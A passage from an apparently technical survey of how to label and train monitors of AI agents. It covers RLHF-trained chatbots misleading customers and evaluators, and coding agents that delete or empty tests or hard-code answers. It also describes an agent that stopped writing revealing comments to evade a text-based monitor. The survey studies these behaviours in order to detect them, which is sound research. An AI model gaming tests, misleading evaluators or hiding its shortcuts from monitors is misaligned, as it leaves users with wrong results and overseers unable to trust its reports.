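If designers knew what evaluators believed, they could account for those beliefs when fitting the reward. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated human in four versions of the software examples. Standard RLHF chose a suboptimal action in all four. The belief-aware method chose the best action in three, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Designers can learn only the average value of the two outcomes from the human's choices, however many comparisons they collect.

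It is hardly practical to write down an evaluator's beliefs exactly, because people differ and nobody forms a belief about every file on a computer. In *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) loosen the requirement so that designers don't need a precise model of these beliefs. They also tentatively propose adapting a large pretrained model until its internal representations mimic evaluators' beliefs, then using those representations to interpret the feedback.

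A belief model would help when designers don't know what people value. For most monitoring reports, they already know that people want the true one, and the difficulty is finding out which one is true. A belief model could explain why evaluators chose the confident report, but computing the reward would still require reading the agent's files to check whether that report was right.

### Showing evaluators the outcome first

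Evaluators can also misjudge what will happen next, even when they have seen everything that has happened so far. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in chatbots that advise customers. Its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for their opinion.

The customer talks to the chatbot until time $k$ and then acts. The customer's utility is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards counting for less:

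$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t$ is the customer's action and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. Liang and colleagues distinguish two estimates of this utility. The foresight value is the utility that the customer expects at the end of the conversation. The hindsight value is the utility expected under a world model, which is a model that predicts how events will unfold:

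$$V_{\mathrm{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b^{H}}[U], \qquad V_{\mathrm{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^{W}}[U]$$

The chatbot can raise the foresight value by making false claims, because these change the customer's belief $b^{H}$. False claims don't change the world model's belief $P^{W}$, as long as the designers keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt. A poor world model may still predict the wrong outcome, but the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues also prove that the error from cutting the simulation short shrinks exponentially with its length.

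#### The shopping simulation

The main test is a simulated shop with ten kinds of product, such as televisions and dishwashers. Each customer sees three options and has one absolute requirement. Each option has a price and eight features, and its description can list a feature as present, list it as absent or not mention it. The chatbot sees the full descriptions, while the customer has to ask about them. The customer then buys an option or leaves.

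Buying nothing gives a utility of 0, and buying something that fails the requirement gives −1. Otherwise, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, one customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and two options had it, priced at \$1,860 and \$1,438. Buying the cheaper one gives a utility of 1, and the more expensive one gives 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that a third television, priced at \$1,010, also had 8K resolution, although its description didn't specify this. The customer bought it. After training with simulated outcomes, the chatbot recommended the \$1,438 television.

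The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each of three settings (the shop, restaurant recommendations and course advice). Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, chose between pairs of conversations and served as the world model. Under immediate feedback, it chose right after the conversations. Under "partial hindsight", it first learned something about the outcome of the purchase, and under "oracle hindsight" it received the full information.

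The researchers trained small chatbots on these choices with two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) fits a reward model, then generates and scores new answers, as in standard RLHF. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot on the recorded pairs without a separate reward model. The shop results for Llama-2-7B are below, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Algorithm | When the evaluator judged | Satisfaction | True utility |
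|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. By the end, customers would on average have been better off buying nothing. PPO did more harm than DPO, perhaps because it kept generating new answers and so could find more ways to please customers. Using simulated outcomes raised true utility above zero with both algorithms, even when the much smaller chatbot model simulated them. Satisfaction was lower, as expected when customers know what they have bought.

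Restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern. Training only on the shop task also affected results on unrelated tests. On the hallucination tests in TrustLLM, a benchmark of trustworthiness, the original Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44, the version trained with immediate feedback averaged 0.43, and the version trained with simulated outcomes averaged 0.50.

#### The user study

Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 people recruited online, using ten shopping scenarios. Half the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. They could ask about the required feature and the price, and they received answers the chatbot had generated in advance. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again,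 and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

The first ratings were almost identical, at 3.74 for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. After participants learned the outcome, they rated the immediate-feedback chatbot 2.65 and the hindsight chatbot 3.71. True utility was −0.16 for the immediate-feedback chatbot and 0.43 for the hindsight chatbot, and their regret rates, based on buyers' decisions to return their purchases, were 64% and 23%. A designer with only the first ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest, hindsight-trained chatbot. For the immediate-feedback chatbot, the first ratings had no significant correlation with true utility.

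A language model supplied all the training preferences in this study, and people took part only after training. To check whether the model could stand in for human labelers, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten training scenarios. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with the majority on all ten, and its shopping decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish that the model is a reliable substitute, since a model that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match it on all ten about once in 18 tries. Majority votes also remove the disagreements and lapses that real preference data contain.

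Partial hindsight can also fail to reveal omissions. In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two options had them, at \$950 and \$770, but the chatbot mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it and learned that it did have adjustable racks, but didn't find out about the cheaper one. Similarly, an evaluator of monitoring reports could be satisfied with a report that correctly describes one problem but leaves out a worse one.

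The shop is a simulator in which a program can determine whether a product meets the requirement, so the researchers could have used the utility formula itself as the reward. Designers of monitors can also compute the reward directly when they know whether the agent deleted a test. Showing outcomes to evaluators is more useful when the facts are available but someone has to judge how much they matter, for example when deciding whether an agent's unrequested change did any real harm.

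### A study of misled evaluators and its audit

In the earlier paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF misleads real people. They trained small language models on two tasks. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In APPS, a programming test, it wrote code. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and they could run programs on their own tests.

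For the reading test, the researchers trained the model against two reward models, one fitted to human judgments of similar answers and the other to human judgments from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

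After training, evaluators approved 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points more of the reading answers and 14.3 points more of the programs, while correctness barely changed. Among answers that were wrong both before and after training, the share that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 points for reading and 18 for programming. Some arguments contained invented evidence, and some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. A detector that had recognised planted sabotage almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993) did no better than chance on these errors.

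An audit has since undermined much of this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to a few hundred. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that the shortened text was not enough to answer 86% to 88% of the questions, so the model being trained had little chance of finding the right answer. The reward models didn't receive the story at all, so they had no way to recognise a right answer. In the auditors' rerun, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

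Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model, the full stories, a newer language model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened its stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. But training no longer raised the reward while lowering accuracy, so the original result also depended on other features of the setup.

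The audit by Chandna and colleagues has gaps too. They didn't repeat the human study, and they retrained the model in only one of the three settings. They found that the code for the programming task cut short about a third of the prompts, but they didn't measure how much this mattered. The original study's first author told them that the reward models' limited view followed earlier work, in which human judges hadn't seen the whole story either. They reply that those judges had other help, and that the original paper never mentions the restriction. They still accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

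The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. The repeated experiment is more useful for designing a monitor's reward. With the newer model, restoring the text raised accuracy from near chance to 72%, even though the reward still came from a model of human preferences. Preference training can teach correct answers when both the model and its scorer have the material needed to recognise them. For a monitor, that material includes the agent's files as well as the report.

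### A million comparisons for a thousand observations

Even a correct preference between two reports gives at most one bit of information, while a direct observation can give the whole answer. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) measured the effect of this limit by training world models from preferences alone. The models had to predict the next state of small puzzles and games after each move.

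The method keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but puts a different quantity in it. In place of a reward, each imagined sequence of moves gets the log-probability that the world model assigns to it:

$$\ell(\text{sequence}) = \sum_{t} \log \hat{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\ell(A) - \ell(B)\big)$$

$\hat{T}$ is the probability the world model assigns to the next state, given the current state and the move. Training on the choices makes realistic sequences more probable and unrealistic ones less so.

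The researchers needed about a million preference labels to reach an error comparable to that from 1,000 observed moves, though the results varied a good deal between games. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.018 for preferences and 0.020 for observations. In a five-by-five sliding puzzle, the error was 0.01 for preferences and 0.66 for observations. A program produced all the preference labels by comparing each sequence with the true outcome, so fatigue and a confident tone could not affect them. Human labels would presumably be noisier, and designers would need more of them.

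The preferences become more useful when an existing world model needs repair. RENEW trains several copies of the model and collects comparisons on the cases where they disagree most. In a three-by-three sliding puzzle, with 100,000 labels in each condition, this roughly halved the final error compared with choosing cases at random. In ten-by-ten mazes, 1,600 targeted labels raised accuracy from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number of random ones raised it to 93.2%. In Sokoban, randomly chosen comparisons made the existing model worse. For oversight, this suggests having people label the cases where several monitors disagree, although this would miss errors that all the monitors share.

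The wording of the question also affects what the labels reward. In one of the paper's illustrations, one imagined route through a maze takes seven steps around a wall and another takes three steps straight through it. An evaluator asked which route is better at reaching the goal may choose the shorter one, which rewards the world model's mistake, but will probably choose the longer one if asked which is more realistic. Similarly, evaluators asked which report is better may reward style. Asking which report the files support directs them to the evidence, but this only helps if they can open the files.

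### What only people can supply

Human preference labels are an expensive and unreliable way to find out whether an agent deleted a test. They are much better suited to questions about what people want that no program can answer, such as whether a formal check captures what someone meant to ask.

*Asking the Right Question* (2026) gives a clear example from mathematics using Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Fermat's Last Theorem has a short statement and a proof that runs to hundreds of pages. If someone writes both in Lean, the computer checks the proof, and a person has to check only that the formal statement means the same thing as the theorem. This is far less work, but it still takes care because, according to the essay, a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

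Questions about AI systems are usually vaguer than theorems. Someone who asks whether a coding agent is "cheating on its tests" may or may not want to count a test that the agent removed because it was obsolete. One program could count every deleted test, while another could count only the deletions that the user hadn't requested. Both would run correctly, so the person who asked has to say which is closer to what they meant. A preference label is the right way to record that choice.

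People also have to decide how serious a problem is and which of two accurate reports is easier to use. Their preferences between written critiques can supply part of this information. Designers can stop evaluators from choosing a well-written false report over a true one by asking them to compare only reports that match the known answer. If both reports mention the deleted test, the gap between their scores reflects clarity, relevance or taste. But training a reward model only on such pairs does not teach it to tell true reports from false ones, so the designer still needs a separate reward for correctness.

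Transluce plans to divide its oversight model's training in a similar way. The model would first learn from program outputs and verifiable rewards. Preferences would be used only at the end, when the model learns to turn ordinary questions into programs. Most examples for this stage would be synthetic, made by a language model that takes an existing program, writes the question it answers and explains the connection. The rest would be people's questions and ratings, which could also expose faults in the synthetic examples. To keep preference training from undoing what the model has already learned, Transluce would mix in earlier training data and penalise large changes to the model.

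This seems the right place for preferences, though raters could still be limited by partial observation. A rater who can't follow the code has to judge the explanation, and may prefer a fluent one even if the program doesn't do what it describes. A designer could apply the idea behind RLHS by running both candidate programs first and showing the rater some cases where their outputs differ. For the question about cheating, the rater might see a run in which the user asked the agent to remove an obsolete test, and decide whether that should count as cheating, which most people can do without reading any code.

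*Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding* describes Docent, a Transluce tool that helps people refine their questions. A user starts with a broad concern, such as whether an agent is reward hacking, and Docent shows examples from the agent's transcripts and asks follow-up questions until the concern is precise. The essay also proposes judging an oversight assistant by how accurately its users can then answer probing questions about the subject model. An assistant that only made its users feel well informed would do badly on this test, but whoever sets the questions needs to know the right answers.

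## Choosing what the label records: attempts, successes or correct steps

Suppose the coding agent deletes its failing test, but its latest edit to the program has broken another test. The test runner still reports a failure, so the agent gains nothing. A designer training a monitor on this run has to decide whether to label it as cheating. The label should be "yes" if it records whether the agent tried to cheat, but "no" if it records whether the cheating worked. Running the tests will confirm that it didn't work.

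Jiang and colleagues measured how much this choice matters. In their 173,561 runs, the small open model Qwen3-8B had up to three turns to solve a competition programming problem, with test feedback between turns. In some runs it could edit the tests, and in others they were read-only. Twelve additional tests per problem, hidden from the model, checked whether the program really worked.

Each run has two labels. Let $A$ mean that the final files contain a shortcut, such as tampering with the tests, hard-coding the expected answers or giving the visible test inputs special treatment. Let $G$ mean that the run passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when a condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the labels are

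$$y_{\text{attempt}} = \mathbf{1}[A], \qquad y_{\text{success}} = \mathbf{1}[A]\cdot\mathbf{1}[G]$$

| What the agent does | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Attempt label | Success label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the failing test, and the rest pass | Pass | Fail | Yes | Yes |
| Deletes the failing test, but another one fails | Fail | Fail | Yes | No |
| Hard-codes some answers in a program that works anyway | Pass | Pass | Yes | No |
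| Makes an honest mistake that the visible tests miss | Pass | Fail | No | No |

Test results alone can't supply either label, because an honest mistake can produce the same results as a successful deletion.

When the agent could edit the tests, its shortcuts seldom worked. For example, emptying the test file is an attempt to cheat, but an empty file never prints the message that counts as a pass. The training data for this version contain 11,003 attempts, of which only 294 succeeded. The success label counts the other 10,709 attempts (97%) as negatives, along with the honest work.

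### Monitors that rank honest runs above cheating

The researchers trained several monitors on each label and tested them on new problems. They calculated AUROC separately for each problem, so that a monitor couldn't score well just by recognising which problems make cheating more likely.

The results below are for problems with editable tests and cover four monitors that use Qwen3-8B's internal states. Two read the states that the model computes as it writes its code. One of these uses averages and last values over the text, and the other uses the eight most suspicious tokens. A third monitor has the model reread the finished files. The fourth, the self-report monitor, adds the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes", then reads the model's state at the end of that answer.

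| Monitor | Finding attempts, trained on attempts | Finding attempts, trained on successes | Finding successes, trained on successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages and last values | 0.962 | 0.303 | 0.987 |
| Most suspicious tokens | 0.981 | 0.650 | 0.968 |
| Rereading the files | 0.998 | 0.133 | 0.927 |
| Self-report | 0.990 | 0.149 | 0.882 |

The monitors trained on successes were good at finding successes. But when the monitor that reread the files scored a shortcut attempt and an honest run on the same problem, it gave the honest run the higher score about 87% of the time. Using it to choose runs for human review would have sent reviewers mostly honest work.

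The training data, rather than the label, could have caused this, since 97.6% of the successful exploits came from the read-only version, where the agent can't tamper with tests. Jiang and colleagues therefore refitted two kinds of monitor on the editable-test runs alone, with 294 positive examples for each label. The monitors trained on attempt labels scored 0.941 and 0.990 at finding attempts, while those trained on success labels scored 0.435 and 0.177. Removing the failed attempts from the training data, where they had counted as negatives, raised the success-trained monitors' scores only to 0.509 and 0.648.

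A monitor trained to detect successes has to learn what a passing run looks like, which probably explains part of the reversal. Classifiers trained only to predict whether a run would pass also ranked attempts below honest runs, at 0.354 and 0.128. A run with a gutted test file presumably looks less like a passing run than an honest run that narrowly fails. The researchers don't think this explains the whole effect.

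The choice of label matters much less when cheating usually works. With read-only tests, 12,036 of the 15,326 attempts in the training data succeeded, so the two labels mostly agreed. The monitor that used the most suspicious tokens found attempts equally well with either label (0.997). Most of the other monitors still scored 0.05 to 0.15 lower on failed attempts when trained on successes. A designer can roughly estimate the risk before training by counting how many of the known attempts succeeded.

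Attempt labels have a drawback too. Monitors trained on them scored only 0.721 to 0.819 at picking out successful exploits, because they also gave high scores to failed ones, as they were trained to do. Designers who need to know which exploits worked can run the hidden tests on the runs the monitor flags. The scores for finding successes are also less certain than the others, because the editable-test problems used for evaluation had only 333 successes, 80% of them on three problems.

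### A judge's label and the runs it missed

The better label came from the GPT-5.4 judge, which read the problem, the original and final tests, the program and the test results, and put each run in one of eight categories. Only $G$ came from running programs, and adding it to the judge's verdict made the success label worse for finding attempts.

The quality of the judge's labels depended on which runs it read. At first, the researchers sent it only runs that had passed the visible tests or changed them, and only if the program had at least 20 characters. They marked the rest as honest. When they later judged 1,000 of the skipped editable-test runs, they found 104 shortcuts. In 99 of these, the agent had emptied or gutted the test file and submitted no program, so the length rule had excluded them. Two monitors trained on the early labels had learned this mistake and scored such runs well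 below honest failures (0.16 and 0.20).

Judging the skipped runs added 8,413 shortcuts to the dataset. A sample of 901 runs that only the simple rule had labelled contained five shortcuts. That rate is too low to change the main result, but it could change the order of monitors whose scores differ by less than about 0.01.

The human audit found nine disagreements between the annotator and the judge. In five of them, the judge had counted edits to the test file, such as changed expected outputs, as shortcuts, and the annotator had not. More runs of the program could not have settled these five, because the disagreement was about what counts as tampering.

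The prompts also affect what an "attempt" means. They told the agent to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and the read-only version said that recognising the example inputs and printing the expected answers would count as success. An agent that does this is arguably following instructions. The shortcut rate in the read-only version fell from 22% to 0.9% when that permission was removed. In the editable version, removing "by any means necessary" made little difference, and 19.5% of runs still took a shortcut. The monitors worked fairly well with the more neutral read-only prompt. At a threshold set on the original data, they caught 70% to 87% of the 37 shortcuts and flagged at most 0.4% of the honest runs.

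### Using the monitor as a penalty

Jiang and colleagues also used their monitor to train the agent. The agent's reward was

$$R - \lambda\psi$$

where $R$ is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise, $\psi$ is the monitor's score between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. An honest failure that the monitor doesn't suspect gets 0. A passing shortcut that the monitor fully detects gets $1-\lambda$, so the penalty has to be greater than 1 before cheating becomes worse than failing honestly.

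The results below come from 120 training steps on a mix of ordinary problems and problems with a deliberately wrong visible test, which a program can pass only by cheating. The researchers then measured cheating on new problems with correct tests.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Reward for a detected, passing shortcut | Passing runs that cheated | All runs that passed honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
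| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | −9 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

A penalty of 0.5 had almost no effect, even though the monitor was accurate. With a penalty of 1, cheating disappeared from the later evaluations when training continued for another 240 steps. In all settings with a penalty of 2 or 10, between 1% and 5% of passing runs cheated, compared with 82% to 91% without a penalty.

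These results show that a monitor trained on attempts can be a useful reward. They don't show that attempt labels were necessary, because no training run used a monitor trained on successes, and every run used read-only tests, where the two kinds of label produce similar monitors. There is still good reason to prefer attempt labels, because a penalty that applies only to successful exploits leaves the agent free to keep trying until one works.

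"Honest" is also a weaker standard than "correct". With a strong penalty, 16% to 17% of attempts passed honestly and also passed the hidden tests, so many of the honest programs were still wrong. Strong penalties can also lead the agent to write no program. After 360 steps with a penalty of 10, more than a fifth of its attempts contained none.

The monitor also has to keep working as the agent changes. When the researchers based the penalty on word frequencies instead of internal states, the agent stopped writing the comments that had revealed its shortcuts. That monitor's AUROC on passing runs fell from 0.96 to 0.14, and cheating rose again to 46% of passing runs.

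### Labelling a step by finishing the solution

Labels for process reward models can mix up behaviour and success in much the same way. Math-Shepherd, for example, labels a step by having a model try to finish the solution from there $K$ times. If $s$ of these continuations reach the right answer, a soft label is the share $s/K$, and a hard label is 1 if $s$ reaches some threshold and 0 otherwise.

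Alibaba's Qwen team used eight continuations and marked a step as correct if any of them succeeded. If each continuation succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{marked correct}) = 1 - (1-p)^8$$

Suppose a step contains an error, but the model repairs it in 20% of attempts. If one success in eight attempts is enough to mark the step correct, the step will be marked correct with probability $1 - 0.8^8$, or 83%. A stricter rule might require at least five successes.

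| Chance that one continuation succeeds | Marked correct if any of 8 succeeds | Marked correct if at least 5 of 8 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | Under 0.1% |
| 20% | 83% | 1% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 36% |
| 80% | Over 99.9% | 94% |

The stricter rule catches the faulty step, but it also rejects good steps on hard problems. If a step is valid but the model finishes the problem only 20% of the time, the strict rule marks the step wrong 99% of the time. No threshold can separate this step from the faulty one, because $p$ is the same for both. More continuations would only improve the estimate of $p$.

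This method would label the coding agent's deletion of the test as good, because nearly every continuation passes the remaining tests once that test is gone. Hidden tests would help, but the deletion could still get a good label if the agent usually went on to fix the bug.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out that labels like these suit a value model, which predicts whether the solution will succeed, rather than a process reward model. They nevertheless found that the lenient rule worked best. Both of their performance measures got worse as they raised the threshold, perhaps because the stricter rules rejected too many valid steps.

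Confusing the two also leads to mistakes in combining step scores. Multiplying the scores gives a sensible overall score for a solution if each one is the chance that a particular step is correct. But if each score is already the chance of reaching the right answer, multiplying them counts the same risk many times, so a solution with a 90% chance of success at each of its ten steps would score only 35%. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on continuations usually did better when they used only the last step's score.

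### More labels, worse error-finding

Zhang and colleagues trained process reward models on labels from three sources. They labelled 860,000 solutions twice, once using continuations and once using a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They also used 264,000 human-labelled solutions from PRM800K. They then tested the models on ProcessBench, a benchmark with human labels, where a model must find the first faulty step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a model that approves everything scores 0.

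| Source of labels | Solutions | Average F1 | F1 on GSM8K (school problems) | F1 on Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best average with less than a third of the data. Continuations worked well on school problems, which the model can usually finish if the steps so far are correct. On olympiad problems, the model trained on continuations found the faulty step only 12.1% of the time and rejected nearly half of the correct solutions.

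Continuations and the judge labelled the same solutions, so comparing them is better controlled than comparing either with the human labels. The human labels cover different solutions, all to problems from the competition dataset MATH, which is also one of ProcessBench's four sources. This overlap could have helped the human labels on the MATH part of the test, but it can't easily explain their lead on olympiad problems.

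The judge's score is out of date. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model even in 2025, reached 87.9 on the same benchmark with only a prompt. A current model would probably produce much better labels as the judge. The weakness of continuations is more lasting, because a stronger model can repair more faulty steps.

#### Why best-of-8 reverses the order

The ranking reverses in the table's last column, which reports best-of-8 selection. In this test, a model writes eight solutions to a problem, the process reward model picks one, and that solution counts as correct if its final answer is right. Human labels came last on this measure and continuations came first.

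Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the many solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Best-of-8 gives credit for choosing such a solution, so a model that detects the fault and marks the solution down can score lower. On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, a model trained on human labels found the fault 38.2% of the time, while one trained on Math-Shepherd's continuation labels found it 3.8% of the time.

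The differences in best-of-8 accuracy are small, and a majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than all three models. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* gives further reason to distrust the measure. In its tests, an early Math-Shepherd model averaged 60.4% and the Qwen team's released 7B model averaged 60.6%. Zhang and colleagues had measured the same two models at 31.5 and 73.5 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the faulty step. Best-of-8 accuracy therefore barely registers a large difference in that ability.

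Repeatedly choosing the versions of a process reward model that do best on best-of-8 can also distort what the model learns. Four of the open models that Zhang and colleagues examined gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. These models seem to have been assessing the answer more than the steps leading to it.

### Repairing continuation labels

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers have tried to correct the simulated ones. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the continuations and the judge agreed on where the first error was. This consensus filter removed about 60% of the 860,000 solutions. A model trained on the rest found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

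The team's released 7B model, trained on a larger set of filtered solutions, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. The judge scored 61.2, so the smaller model must have learned more than how to copy it. Labels from continuations tend to miss errors that a model can repair, while a judge misses errors that are hard to spot, so requiring the two to agree probably removes many mistakes of both kinds. It can't remove mistakes that both methods make, and the discarded solutions may well include the hardest ones.

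Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, instead relabel some successful continuations before counting them. Suppose a step contains the error 7 × 8 = 54, and a continuation changes 54 to 56 and reaches the right answer. Ordinary labelling would count this continuation as a success for the step. Their method uses a judge model to check whether a successful continuation explicitly revised the step. If it did, the continuation counts as a failure for that step.

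The researchers compared the corrected and uncorrected labels with human labels from PRM800K. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both wrote the continuations and acted as the judge, the correction raised the labels' F1 score from 0.521 to 0.685. Using a bigger model instead of the correction helped much less. Uncorrected labels from a general 32B model scored 0.549, while those from a 1.5B mathematics model scored 0.698, perhaps because the bigger model repaired more of the errors that its continuations were meant to expose.

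Valid steps can still get bad labels when the model fails later. Xie and colleagues address this by training a process reward model, replacing any label that differs sharply from its prediction, and training again. This could easily entrench the reward model's mistakes, so the method relies on the judge having removed most of the bad labels first. On ProcessBench, the average F1 was 30.4 with ordinary continuation labels, 44.3 after the judge's corrections and 57.4 after the repeated training.

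*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses no outside judge. It first measures how often the labelling model solves each problem from the beginning. If the model rarely succeeds, its continuations tend to fail even after valid steps, so the labels place the first error too early. A more capable model often repairs the first error and fails only after several more, so the labels place that first error too late.

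*SCAN* mostly avoids problems that the labelling model can't solve reliably. It also divides the model's success rate after a given step by its success rate from the start of the problem, capping the result at 1. If the model solves a problem 40% of the time both from the start and after a given step, the step has done no apparent harm, so its label becomes 1 instead of 0.4. The method applies these adjusted labels to the steps just before the apparent error, where the error's location is least certain.

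Process reward models trained this way averaged 56.8 on ProcessBench with 101,000 solutions and 59.1 with 197,000, compared with 56.5 for the model trained on human labels. This is good evidence that simulated labels can compete with human ones. But the larger *SCAN* model gained most on school problems (80.9 against 68.2) and did worse on problems from OlympiadBench (45.9 against 50.7). It recognised only 47.8% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 87.3% for the model trained on human labels, so as a monitor it would wrongly flag about half of the correct solutions to such problems.

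### Training a critic on either kind of label

Critics can learn from the same labels. In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model to assess each step of a mathematical solution in detail and then name the first faulty one. In reinforcement learning, the critic got a reward of 1 if it named the right step, or correctly reported that there was no error, and 0 otherwise. The reward did not depend on whether the critique helped anyone repair the solution.

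The researchers used a stricter rule than the Qwen team for their simulated labels. They labeled a step as the first error only if every continuation from that step and from each later step failed, while more than half of the continuations from each earlier step succeeded. They discarded wrong solutions that had no such step. With eight continuations, a faulty step that a model can repair 20% of the time would pass as valid only 1% of the time. About 82% of the time, the solution would be discarded, so the rule avoids bad labels by giving up a lot of data.

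Before reinforcement learning, the critic had an average F1 of 54.1 across six sets of problems. Training on 14,200 simulated labels raised it to 63.5, and training on 40,700 human labels raised it to 67.1. The two versions scored almost the same on one set of school problems, at 77.2 and 77.3. The human labels had their largest advantage on MATH (72.9 against 65.9), whose problems come from the same source as PRM800K's.

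The gap is hard to interpret because the human-labelled set was almost three times as large and contained different problems. The critic with simulated labels also relied on human ones, because Yang and colleagues had prepared both versions with about 4,500 written critiques, keeping only those whose verdicts matched human labels from PRM800K. So the experiment shows that a critic with a little human supervision can improve a good deal when trained on carefully filtered simulated labels, but not how well it would have done without that supervision.

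### When trained step scores beat outcomes

Success can be the right thing to record when the model in training has a task to complete. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, trained agents to operate a computer and play text-based games, along with a reward model that judged each step. For a run with outcome $O$, which is 1 for success and −1 for failure, step $i$ gets the reward

$$R_i = O + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_{ij}$$

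where each $S_{ij}$ is one of $m$ independent verdicts on the step, either 1 or −1. The researchers used three verdicts. A step that all three approve therefore gets 2 in a successful run and 0 in a failed one.

The reward model learns at the same time, and each of its verdicts gets the reward $R_i S_{ij}$. If a run fails and two of the three verdicts approve a step, the step's reward is $-1 + \tfrac{1}{3} = -\tfrac{2}{3}$, so the approving verdicts get $-\tfrac{2}{3}$ and the disapproving one gets $\tfrac{2}{3}$. Over many runs, this teaches the reward model to give verdicts that fit both the run's outcome and its own majority.

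The reward model also got better at judging individual steps, despite what sounds like the same fault as in continuation labels. In the full system, which also adjusted task difficulty, the reward model's accuracy on step correctness rose from 86.0% to 91.3% for computer use and from 47.0% to 56.4% for the text game ALFWorld. The agent's success rate on familiar kinds of ALFWorld task rose from 39.0% to 60.2%, compared with 51.1% when the reward model and tasks were fixed.

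Wang and colleagues report that step scores from the trained reward model were a better training signal than outcomes that rely on human labels. This is plausible for long tasks, because a single pass or fail at the end gives little information about which steps helped, and a computer-use agent could take up to 30 steps in each training run. But the reward model had learned partly from those outcomes, so the result doesn't show that designers can do without them.

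The most accurate judge of steps is not always the best reward. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* trained one model on PRM800K's human step labels and another on the same solutions without labels, using a language model's own estimates of where the errors were. The model trained without labels averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, well below the best supervised models. But when each was used as the reward for training a 7B mathematics model, training with the human-labelled reward model collapsed within 50 iterations, while training with the unlabelled one ran to the end with no sign of reward hacking.

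These experiments used step scores to improve an agent or a mathematics model. For that purpose, a score that helps predict success is useful even if it is sometimes wrong about the step. A monitor, however, has to report what the agent did, whether or not it helped the agent succeed. For example, deleting a failing test makes the agent's code more likely to pass, so a monitor trained on predictions of success would tend to approve the deletion.

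## Scoring an answer against the known truth

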